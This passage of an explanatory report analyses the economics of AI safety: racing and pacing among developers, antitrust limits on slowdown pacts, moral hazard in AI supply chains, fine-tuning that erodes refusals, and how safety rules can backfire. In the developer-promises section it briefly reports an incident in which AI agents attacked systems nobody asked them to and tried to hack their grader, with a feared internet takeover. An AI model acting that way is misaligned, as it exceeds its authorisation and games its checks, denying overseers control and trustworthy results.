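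"Low" here means low for the firms, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own lost profits. A risk that leads both firms to race could still be far too high for everyone else. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But the firms cannot speed up the threshold themselves, so the model does not cover free-riding on safety research.

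Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can develop a model internally for a period *L* before its rival sees it. If the firm secretly races during that time, it builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the lead remains. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. At the highest hazards they can sustain it whatever the delay, and at the lowest they can't sustain it at all.

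Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the opposite conclusion, that risk rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The difference probably comes from timing. Their teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for breaking away, but only after they see it happen. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the position of companies that release new AI models every few months. It also gives a firm a selfish reason to let outsiders watch its internal work, since a rival that can see the firm is pacing has less reason to race.

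### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues reached a similar view of trust with much simpler mathematics. They identified five conditions that make a company more likely to take care when it expects others to do the same. Each corresponds to one term in the inequality from the first section:

| Condition | Change in the inequality | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *p*, the probability that the rival is careful | Evidence that the rival is keeping its word |
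| Shared upside | Higher *a*, the payoff if both are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Higher *b*, the payoff from being careful alone | The same customers, who make care less costly if the rival is careless |
| Low advantage | Lower *c*, the payoff from being careless alone | Fines or damages for cutting corners |
| Shared downside | Lower *d*, the payoff if both are careless | A disaster, or regulation, that hurts the whole industry |

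The conditions can partly replace one another. In the last example in the first section, a firm took care only if *p* was above one half. If *d* falls from 1 to 0.5, or *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, the required trust drops to one third. Companies that distrust each other might therefore still cooperate if they were frightened enough of what would happen otherwise.

### What developers have promised

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Later policies have made developers' safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce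 the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. The company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

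These clauses make some sense for misuse, where protection depends on the least guarded model, but much less for accidents or loss of control, where a second unsafe system adds another source of danger. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds to the hazard whatever the other labs do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow down together. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Another was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

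The proposal has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Fudenberg and Koh's model most directly supports the use of outside evaluators, because they would shorten the time a company could race undetected.

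The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon expressed support, but critics doubted the motives behind the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others have warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

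The suspicion is reasonable, because a common slowdown tends to keep the leading developers ahead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, since developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Gan's model, the common rule works because no developer gains ground on the others. A slowdown could both reduce the danger and protect the leaders, so the plan is not necessarily bad for everyone else just because Anthropic would benefit.

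### Competition law

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, covers more than price agreements. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers did not allege that the companies' safety concerns were fake.

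The plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treated the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this reasoning, companies may hesitate to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

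AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Antitrust specialists seem to oppose an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed experts about the idea. Most opposed it, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that regulators should explain what existing law allows, for example by reviewing a proposed agreement before companies carry it out.

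American courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. Safety may not count as such a benefit. One expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

The law is therefore likely to be most lenient toward the kinds of cooperation that matter least in Gan's model. Rivals can probably develop safety standards together, and a company can invite evaluators in without anyone else's agreement. An agreement on speed is legally riskier, because customers benefit when companies compete to improve their products. A speed limit set by law would avoid this problem, since companies could obey it without agreeing among themselves. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulating frontier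 AI in advance, and Amodei's November essay proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors.

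## Hidden safety effort in a supply chain

A developer and its customers can write safety duties into an ordinary contract, which rival developers can't do with each other. But they can base rewards and penalties only on what both sides can observe, and a buyer often can't tell how much safety work went into an AI product.

### A skipped test

Suppose a firm chooses how much effort *e* to put into safety and bears a share *s* of any harm. Moral hazard exists when *s* is less than 1 and nobody else can observe *e* well enough to base a payment on it. The firm then stops adding effort when another unit would cost it more than *s* times the harm that unit would prevent. A buyer who could observe the effort could pay the firm for more of it. If the firm bore all the harm and could afford to pay for it, it would take the right amount of care even if nobody could observe its effort.

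For example, a firm adapts a language model at a fixed price for a company that makes AI medical scribes, which write notes on patient visits. After the last round of fine-tuning, the firm skips a week of retesting that would have shown that the model now sometimes invents allergies. The scribe maker cannot tell whether the model was retested, and it will have to deal with most of the complaints. Skipping the tests is moral hazard, but the same faulty notes could have other causes.

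Perhaps the firm tested the model as carefully as it could, but knew when it bid for the contract that it lacked the medical expertise to spot invented allergies. Economists call this **adverse selection**. The firm hid its type, which was settled before the contract began, so a stronger incentive to work hard would not help much. The scribe maker would need a better way to choose suppliers, perhaps by offering terms that only a competent firm would accept.

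Or the two firms may have agreed to skip the test and share the savings, because patients would bear most of the harm. That is an externality, and neither firm hid anything from the other. Finally, several firms that use the same base model may each have waited for another to run the test and publish the results, which is free-riding on a public good.

One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine that the scribe maker receives a complete log of every test. The scribe maker could then refuse to pay for an untested model, which would end the moral hazard. But the log would not make an incompetent firm competent or stop two firms from saving money at patients' expense. It also would not give the scribe maker a reason to pay for a test that a competitor might run and publish anyway.

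### Why dividing the loss is not enough

Agreeing to share the cost of whatever goes wrong can't fully solve the problem when firms can't observe one another's care. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzed a case in which several people or firms contribute to one result, nobody can observe their separate efforts, and they always divide the whole result among themselves. It showed that no rule for dividing the result makes efficient effort by everyone an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own effort alone.

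Take two firms. A unit of effort by either removes a unit of expected harm, and *e* units cost a firm *e*²/2. Each firm works until the next unit would cost as much as the firm itself saves:

| What the firms pay | Effort of each | Harm removed | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm pays for all the harm | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each pays for half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
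| Each pays for all of it | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last arrangement gives efficient effort, but the firms together pay for the harm twice. If the expected harm starts at 3, their effort reduces it to 1, and they pay 2 between them. Somebody outside the group has to keep the extra 1. If the firms got it back in equal parts, each would in effect pay for half the harm and would return to an effort of 0.5.

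The theorem also covers more complicated rules, such as sudden penalties when a target is missed. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, explains why. Since nobody knows who caused a small shortfall, every firm must lose at least as much from it as that firm could have saved by causing it. At the efficient level of effort, this saving is about as large as the shortfall itself. With two firms, the losses must therefore add up to about twice the shortfall, but if the firms only divide the result between them, their combined loss equals the shortfall.

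Holmstrom thought companies with outside owners had an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can keep the money that the workers forfeit. A supply chain often has nobody in that position. A regulator could take that role by collecting fines, but a private company that collected them would profit from accidents, so the firms would have to trust it not to want one.

The result also depends on what people can observe and how they feel about risk. *Joint Production in Teams* considers outcomes with several measurable aspects, which for a scribe might be misheard words, invented findings and errors that doctors missed on the screen. Firms can then generally share efficiently without an outsider if the number of measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of firms. Two firms with one choice each would need at least three measures, while ten would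 need only two. With more firms, it is probably easier to find one that could not have caused the problem and pay the others' penalties to it.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that bringing in an outsider does not generally produce efficient effort if team members dislike risk. The members could sometimes achieve it without an outsider through a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when the result is poor, but most suppliers would probably refuse to sign one.

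### Remedies in ordinary supply chains

Manufacturers have several ways to encourage careful work by suppliers, and each depends on somebody being able to observe something:

| Remedy | How it encourages care | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The buyer rejects faulty work | The fault, at delivery |
| Warranty | The supplier pays for repair or replacement | A failure during the warranty period, and whether the buyer misused the product |
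| Indemnity | The supplier covers the buyer's legal costs or damages | A claim of the kind the clause covers, and often which component caused it |
| Deferred payment | The buyer pays later, and only if no fault has appeared | The fault, before payment is due |
| Shared recall costs | Each firm pays part of the cost | The recall and its cost; if shares depend on fault, the component that failed |
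| Traceability | The buyer can direct a penalty at the right firm | Whose component, in which version, went into each product |
| Vertical integration | One owner bears the losses of both stages | The work itself, through the owner's managers |

Some of these remedies create moral hazard for the other party. A clinic with a full indemnity from its scribe maker has less reason to give doctors time to check their notes. Hopkins and colleagues point out that vertical integration makes it easier for teams to fix problems together, since they do not need to get information from another company. But employees can hide effort too, and Holmstrom's theorem applies to them as much as to separate firms.

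*Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares inspection with deferred payment as ways to deter suppliers from secretly cutting corners. It finds that deferred payment can deter cheating completely, but inspection cannot. One likely reason is that a buyer that expected no cheating would stop paying for inspections, whereas deferred payment needs no such effort from the buyer. If a supplier is waiting for a payment of 100 and could save 20 by cheating, cheating loses money on average once the chance of discovery before the payment date is above 20%.

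In Babich and Tang's model, combining deferred payment with inspection was no better than using the better of the two alone. Deferred payment was better when the supplier had little to gain from cheating or the consequences were mild. Their results therefore favour inspection where the danger is greatest, even though it can't rule out cheating. In a later model, *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* (2015), it was sometimes best to defer only part of the payment, depending partly on how information about defects accumulated. Information about an AI scribe's defects may accumulate slowly. If a doctor has signed a wrong note without noticing, the clinic gains little from withholding payment for a month.

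Chao, Iravani and Savaskan (2009), in *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts*, looked for a way to share recall costs when a manufacturer and its supplier cannot observe each other's effort. In their model, the product fails if either firm's component fails, and the first failure leads to a recall of every unit sold. Chao's thesis, *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (2007), contains an earlier version of the model.

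Suppose a recall costs $10 million and each component has a failure rate of 1 over the contract period. The chance of a recall is then 86%. If the supplier halves its own rate, the chance falls to 78%, which saves the two firms $0.88 million on average. How much of this the supplier gains depends on the contract:

- If the firms split the cost equally, the supplier saves only $0.44 million, so it does too little.
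- If the firm at fault pays everything, the supplier saves $1.73 million. Its improvement prevents some recalls, but it also makes it more likely that the manufacturer's component will be the first to fail. The supplier might therefore spend $1.5 million to save the two firms $0.88 million.

The solution is to charge the firm at fault the full cost of early failures and split the cost of later ones equally. If efficient care would leave each firm with a failure rate of 0.5, the switch should come 46% of the way through the contract. Both firms then choose the efficient effort. A contract that always charges the firm at fault a larger share of the cost, but not all of it, can also achieve this, although Chao and colleagues found it less profitable. These results are consistent with Holmstrom because the firms can find out which component failed, not only that the product failed.

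"Too much" effort here means more than is best for the two firms. The model includes the cost of the recall, including lost goodwill, but leaves out uncompensated injuries. If the harm from those injuries is large, charging the firm at fault for every failure might be better for the public.

Firms must also have a reason to investigate. When Lenovo recalled 205,000 laptop batteries in 2007, it replaced them before anyone knew why they overheated. According to Chao, a detailed investigation came only after Lenovo wanted Sanyo, the manufacturer, to share the $17 million cost. A supplier's ability to pay is also limited. A 2003 recall of faulty ignition coils cost Volkswagen $83 million, about twice the annual revenue of the company that supplied them.

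If nobody can trace a failure to one component, as is often the case with a fine-tuned model, the firms have to split its cost in fixed shares, which leads to too little safety effort.

### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when every training example is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 138 versions of eight open-weight chat models, fine-tuned on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

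The effect depended heavily on the training data. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, originally helped with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After brief training on general instructions or coding tasks, it helped with between 34% and 59%. After training on maths problems or medical exam questions, the figure was never above 1.4%. But the same maths problems badly weakened the safety of another model, OLMo-2-13B, so a developer can't rely on a list of safe datasets.

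The results also varied by chance, typically by 5 points and in one case by 26, when Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random settings. A good test result for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next version will do well, even if the firm changed nothing on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council, recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and testing, with the various settings a user could choose. This is expensive, and a buyer who receives only the final model cannot easily tell whether the seller did it.

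Medical models show how much this could matter to a buyer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as poisoning and overdoses. The standard version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Two medical models based on it gave unsafe answers to 4.8% and, in the case of UltraMedical, 61.2%. The study does not establish which part of the adaptation caused the difference, and another AI model scored the answers. Still, a clinic using UltraMedical that relied on the original model's safety record could have underestimated the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of nearly 40.

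Even a buyer that runs its own tests may miss the problem. Evaluators often use a second AI model, called a guard, to score the answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how reliable these scores are in different languages. Earlier research had found that harmless fine-tuning affects safety unevenly across languages, so a scribe that passes its tests in English may need separate tests for patients who speak Korean.

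The firm that did the fine-tuning is in a better position to find and repair the damage because it has the training records. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a set of tools for that firm to use. Its developers based their repair advice on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and it is unclear whether the advice works on someone else's model without training records. Such models are common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models on public websites, where organisations can get one without repeating the original safety training.

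Cao and colleagues found that all 138 versions still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even the versions that helped with most harmful requests. A repair may therefore only need to restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

These experiments show that careful retesting matters and is hard to verify, which are the conditions for moral hazard, but they did not measure how much testing companies do. The experiments on repeated training also used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial product built on a frontier model.

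### Warnings that nobody checks

Firms sometimes fail to act on a danger even when it is public. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Some used a file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the model. Others had possible backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input.

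Of these models, 3,757 appeared in public code on GitHub, across more than 5,000 projects. They also appeared in 1,239 apps on Hugging Face, and developers had fine-tuned some of them into 419 further models. One flagged text classifier had 24 such descendants, and developers had switched only four of them to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 code files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where a model came from or whether it was safe to load. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

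Attackers had not necessarily broken into these 5,000 projects. The flagged model that appeared most often was a dummy that Hugging Face uses for software tests, and a project can mention a model without loading it. The study also doesn't show whether developers were careless or simply unaware of the warnings. But a customer who buys an app built this way can't easily tell whether the developer looked at the warning, and would bear much of the loss from an attack.

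### Failures that belong to no single component

A product may fail even if every firm in the supply chain tests its own part carefully. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model follows that classification and writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood.

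Neumann and Singh argue that audits usually examine either the model alone or the finished application. An audit of the model would miss this failure, while an audit of the application might find it but would not show which combination of components produced it. Much like Holmstrom's teams, the firms would then have a joint result and no good way to divide the blame. AI agents make auditing harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so an auditor may not know in advance which components to test together.

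Hopkins and colleagues note that a company usually knows its direct suppliers, but not how those suppliers depend on one another. For instance, an upstream developer may have already trained a model on a hospital's records. A firm that fine-tunes the model on the same records without knowing this may make it overconfident about similar patients. A warranty or indemnity from one supplier doesn't deal well with this kind of failure, because each supplier can truthfully say that its own part worked.

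### What OpenAI leaves to its customers

An upstream developer can observe more if customers fine-tune on its computers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, explains that the company tests each model fine-tuned on its platform in 13 categories, including self-harm, violence and illegal advice. It blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. This inspection by the supplier protects the public from some of a customer's mistakes. But the categories do not include invented allergies, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

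OpenAI is closing this platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need fine-tuning. If fewer customers do need it, one source of hidden damage will shrink. But customers who still want to fine-tune may move to open-weight models, whose developers cannot inspect the result.

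Customers also have to adapt when OpenAI retires a model. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it can act faster for safety or legal reasons. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, shuts down on 11 December 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the date. A scribe maker that built on it has had to choose a replacement and repeat its tests, and a clinic knows the model has changed only if the scribe maker tells it.

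These documents divide up the work of testing, but who pays when a test misses something depends on the customer's contract. An indemnity that covered only copyright claims, for example, would not help a clinic whose patient received the wrong drug.

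## What happens when safety rules bind only one firm in the chain

Where contracts between suppliers and buyers fail, a government can set a safety standard, but it has to decide which firm must meet it. One argument for choosing the downstream firm is that it knows how people will use the product. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech compares regulating only that firm to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their large suppliers. The suppliers might then check less, expecting the restaurants to catch their mistakes.

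Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used a mathematical model to show that a weak safety rule can make an AI product less safe than no rule at all if it falls only or mainly on downstream firms. In the model, a rule that binds only the upstream developer never reduces safety. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, and the headline of Yildirim's (2026) news report, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the finding.

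### One developer and one downstream firm

In the simplest version, an upstream developer brings a model to a safety level *x*, at a cost of *x*². A downstream firm then raises it to a final level *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue of *y*. If the two firms split this equally, their payoffs are:

- developer: *y*/2 − *x*²
- downstream firm: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

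A regulator can set a minimum for *x*, *y* or both. Either firm can withdraw if it would lose money, and then both get nothing.

Without rules, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to ensure that the product reaches 0.49. This changes the developer's incentives even though the product already meets the standard, because the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 even if it gets no help. By doing no safety work, the developer saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue.

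The developer could not have gained this way before the rule. If it had done nothing, the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25, and both firms would have earned less from the less safe product. The rule protects the developer from this loss.

The model's formulas give these results for different rules:

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
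|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A downstream safety floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor of 0.38 reduces safety by about a quarter, while a floor of 0.49 barely reduces it. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer. The developer then does just enough to keep the downstream firm in business, which leaves that firm with no profit.

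A "weak" floor is therefore one at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. A regulator could easily set one by accident, for example by writing current good practice into a rule for downstream firms.

The possible damage also depends on the developer's share of revenue. If its share is 10%, it contributes only 0.05 of the original 0.50, and a weak floor can reduce safety to 0.475 at worst. Laufer and colleagues found that a larger developer share widens the range of floors that backfire and increases the loss of safety.

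Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak safety floor for the downstream firm backfires. In a later version of the paper, the firms also choose how much to invest in performance, and a weak floor can still backfire if both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. A rule could not reduce safety if the market produced none without it.

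Rules that bind both firms do not guarantee a good result either. With minimums of 0.1 for the upstream developer and 0.45 for the downstream firm, the developer does only the required 0.1 and safety falls to 0.45.

Firms that know about a rule in advance might negotiate a different split. In the paper's appendix, they choose the share that gives them the highest combined payoff under the floor of 0.49. The developer then gets 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%, and does half the safety work. Its payoff is 0.37 and the downstream firm's is zero. Their combined payoff is almost as high as the 0.375 they had without the rule, but safety is still only 0.49. It is hard to see why the downstream firm would accept this. However, such rules also backfired in the paper's simulations of other kinds of bargaining, including one that maximises the payoff of whichever firm does worse.

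### A promise the firms cannot make alone

With floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, both firms do better than without rules. Their combined payoff of 0.5 is the highest they can achieve, but this doesn't explain why they need a regulator to reach it.

Suppose the two firms simply agree to add 0.5 each. Once the developer has done its part, the downstream firm gets 0.25 if it keeps its promise, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it had without the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it does not do the extra work. As in Holmstrom's theorem, each firm does too little because it receives only part of what its effort produces.

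A floor for the downstream firm alone would not make the agreement work, because the developer would cut its own contribution to 0.29 and take all the profit. With both floors, neither firm can take advantage of the other. Economists call this a **commitment device**, because it lets people make promises they would otherwise have a reason to break. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In the example, the firms would together be willing to pay up to 0.125 for it. Companies may also ask for rules that they expect to hurt their competitors more than themselves, but this model cannot show that because it has only one developer.

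If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce these floors, the two firms could perhaps write the same requirements into a contract, which would weaken the argument. In the model, they can only agree on how to split the revenue, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might work better. Regulation is more useful if the regulator can inspect things that a customer can't, such as a developer's internal test results. It may also save a developer from negotiating safety terms with thousands of customers.

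### Several competing downstream firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells to several competing firms, and finds that weak rules do not backfire. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first invests in safety training for its model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the agencies face fines or damage to their reputations when accidents happen. The developer benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

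Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals. Much of the firm's gain is therefore profit that its rivals lose. In one example, five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety training halves the accident costs that training can prevent. If the developer does not do all the work itself, each product gets about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

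This is still about 3% less than the level that would maximise profits and customers' gains combined, and that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Competition can also reduce the firms' profits so much that they invest less in safety overall.

The developer's safety work helps every customer at once, but the developer receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as each customer, it receives half the benefit. If the value of its training to customers also grows with the square root of the amount, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best. The products may be just as safe, because the downstream firms make up the difference, but each firm must pay for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The customers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more,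 but each negotiates separately, after the developer has already decided how much to do.

In Tsoy's model, each downstream firm aims for a certain total amount of safety and adds whatever the developer has not provided. If the target is 100 and the developer provides 40, each firm adds 60. A rule requiring downstream firms to bring their products to at least 90 changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 raises every product to 120 without causing the developer to do less. A rule requiring the developer to provide at least 60 leaves the total at 100, because each downstream firm cuts its own contribution to 40. This saves the downstream firms some work, but a minimum for the developer makes the products safer only if it exceeds 100.

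The two models therefore disagree about upstream rules as well:

| Rule | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak downstream floor | Can reduce safety | Changes nothing |
| Strict downstream floor | Raises safety, but can leave the downstream firm with no profit | Raises safety, but firms may stop using AI |
| Upstream floor above what the developer already does | Raises safety | Raises safety only if it exceeds the downstream firms' own target |

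Tsoy also considers making the developer pay part of the accident costs. If this moves costs from the downstream firms without adding to the total, the developer raises its fees to compensate and safety stays the same. This version assumes that the developer and each customer negotiate over the customer's safety work as well as the fee, which would be difficult if the developer could not observe that work.

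### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost formula and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Competition is probably not the main reason, because Tsoy's formulas imply that even a single downstream firm would make up for whatever the developer left undone.

The timing of the fee seems more important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix their shares of the revenue before either invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to its customer. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a customer that has to do more safety work pays a lower fee.

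In the two-firm example, the rule no longer backfires if the only change is that the firms wait until the developer has invested, then agree on a fixed fee that splits the remaining profit equally. Without rules, the developer adds 0.25 and the downstream firm adds 0.5, so the product reaches 0.75. Now suppose the regulator sets a downstream floor of 0.74. If the developer adds nothing, the downstream firm has to spend about 0.55 on safety, which leaves only 0.19 to split. The developer then gets 0.096, compared with 0.1875 if it keeps adding 0.25, so it has no reason to stop.

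Real prices probably fall between these two cases. A developer that sells at a public list price does not adjust it to each customer's safety costs, but customers with high costs may move to another developer. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between developers for future research. Tsoy argues that competition would lower fees without changing how much developers invest, provided customers find it hard to switch.

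Both models also assume that a downstream firm can make up for the developer's missing work, which may not be true. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. Its maker can test the software in clinics and monitor errors, but can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If the developer did less safety work, some customers might be unable to meet the standard and the developer would lose their business, which would make backfiring less likely. But if the regulator's tests also missed the inherited weaknesses, a product could pass while being much less safe than before.

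Both models also leave out the possibility that the downstream firm makes the product less safe by accident, as happened in many of the fine-tuning experiments by Cao and colleagues.

### If the regulator cannot enforce the rule

Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and make firms comply. This is a strong assumption in the two-firm example because, once the developer has stopped contributing, the downstream firm gets 0.005 if it obeys the 0.49 floor and 0.0625 if it ignores the floor and avoids punishment.

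If the developer cuts its own work and its customer ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25 and the developer gets only 0.125. Cutting is therefore worthwhile only if the developer thinks the customer is at least 52% likely to comply. Poor enforcement makes the rule less likely to backfire, but it also makes the result worse if the developer wrongly expects compliance.

Neither model is a good guide to catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers smaller errors that become rarer with more safety training. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that customers pay for and do not count harm to anyone else, so the safety floors that are best for the two firms could still be too low for the public. If a base model had a dangerous capability that downstream firms could not remove, even a strict rule on those firms might achieve little.

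### How to test the backfiring result

Neither paper measures what real firms do, and Laufer writes that the model is not a measure of any existing law. To test it, researchers could study a new rule that applied to downstream firms in one field, such as medicine, while developers' duties stayed the same. They would need to know how safe the products were before the rule, because otherwise they could not tell whether the floor was weak. They would also need:

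- results from the same safety tests on base models released before and after the government announced the rule
- what developers and downstream firms each spent on safety
- the fees that downstream firms paid, and when they agreed on them

If Laufer and colleagues are right, a weak rule should lead developers to spend less on safety and downstream firms to spend more, and products that were safer than the rule requires should end up just meeting it. If Tsoy is right, a weak rule should have none of these effects. The fees downstream firms pay for models would help explain the result, since a weak rule is less likely to backfire if these firms pay less for a model that leaves them with more safety work.

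Base models change every few months for many other reasons, so researchers would also need a comparison group. Many products in fields without the new rule would be a poor choice because they use the same base models, so the rule could affect them too. Suppose the developer in the two-firm example serves three downstream firms, in medicine, law and finance, and gets half of each one's revenue. Without rules, it contributes 0.75, and all three products reach 1. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.99 for the medical product only, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.5. The medical firm makes up most of the difference, so its product falls only to 0.99, but the legal and financial products fall to 0.75.

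A study comparing medical products with legal ones would then suggest that the rule had worked, even though it had made every product less safe. A better study would compare developers that earn a lot from medical customers with those that earn little from them. But there are few large developers, so the evidence might remain weak for years. Experiments in which people play the roles of the two firms could test the basic mechanism sooner, but they would not show how real AI companies set their fees.

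## What liability can and cannot do when several firms cause one harm

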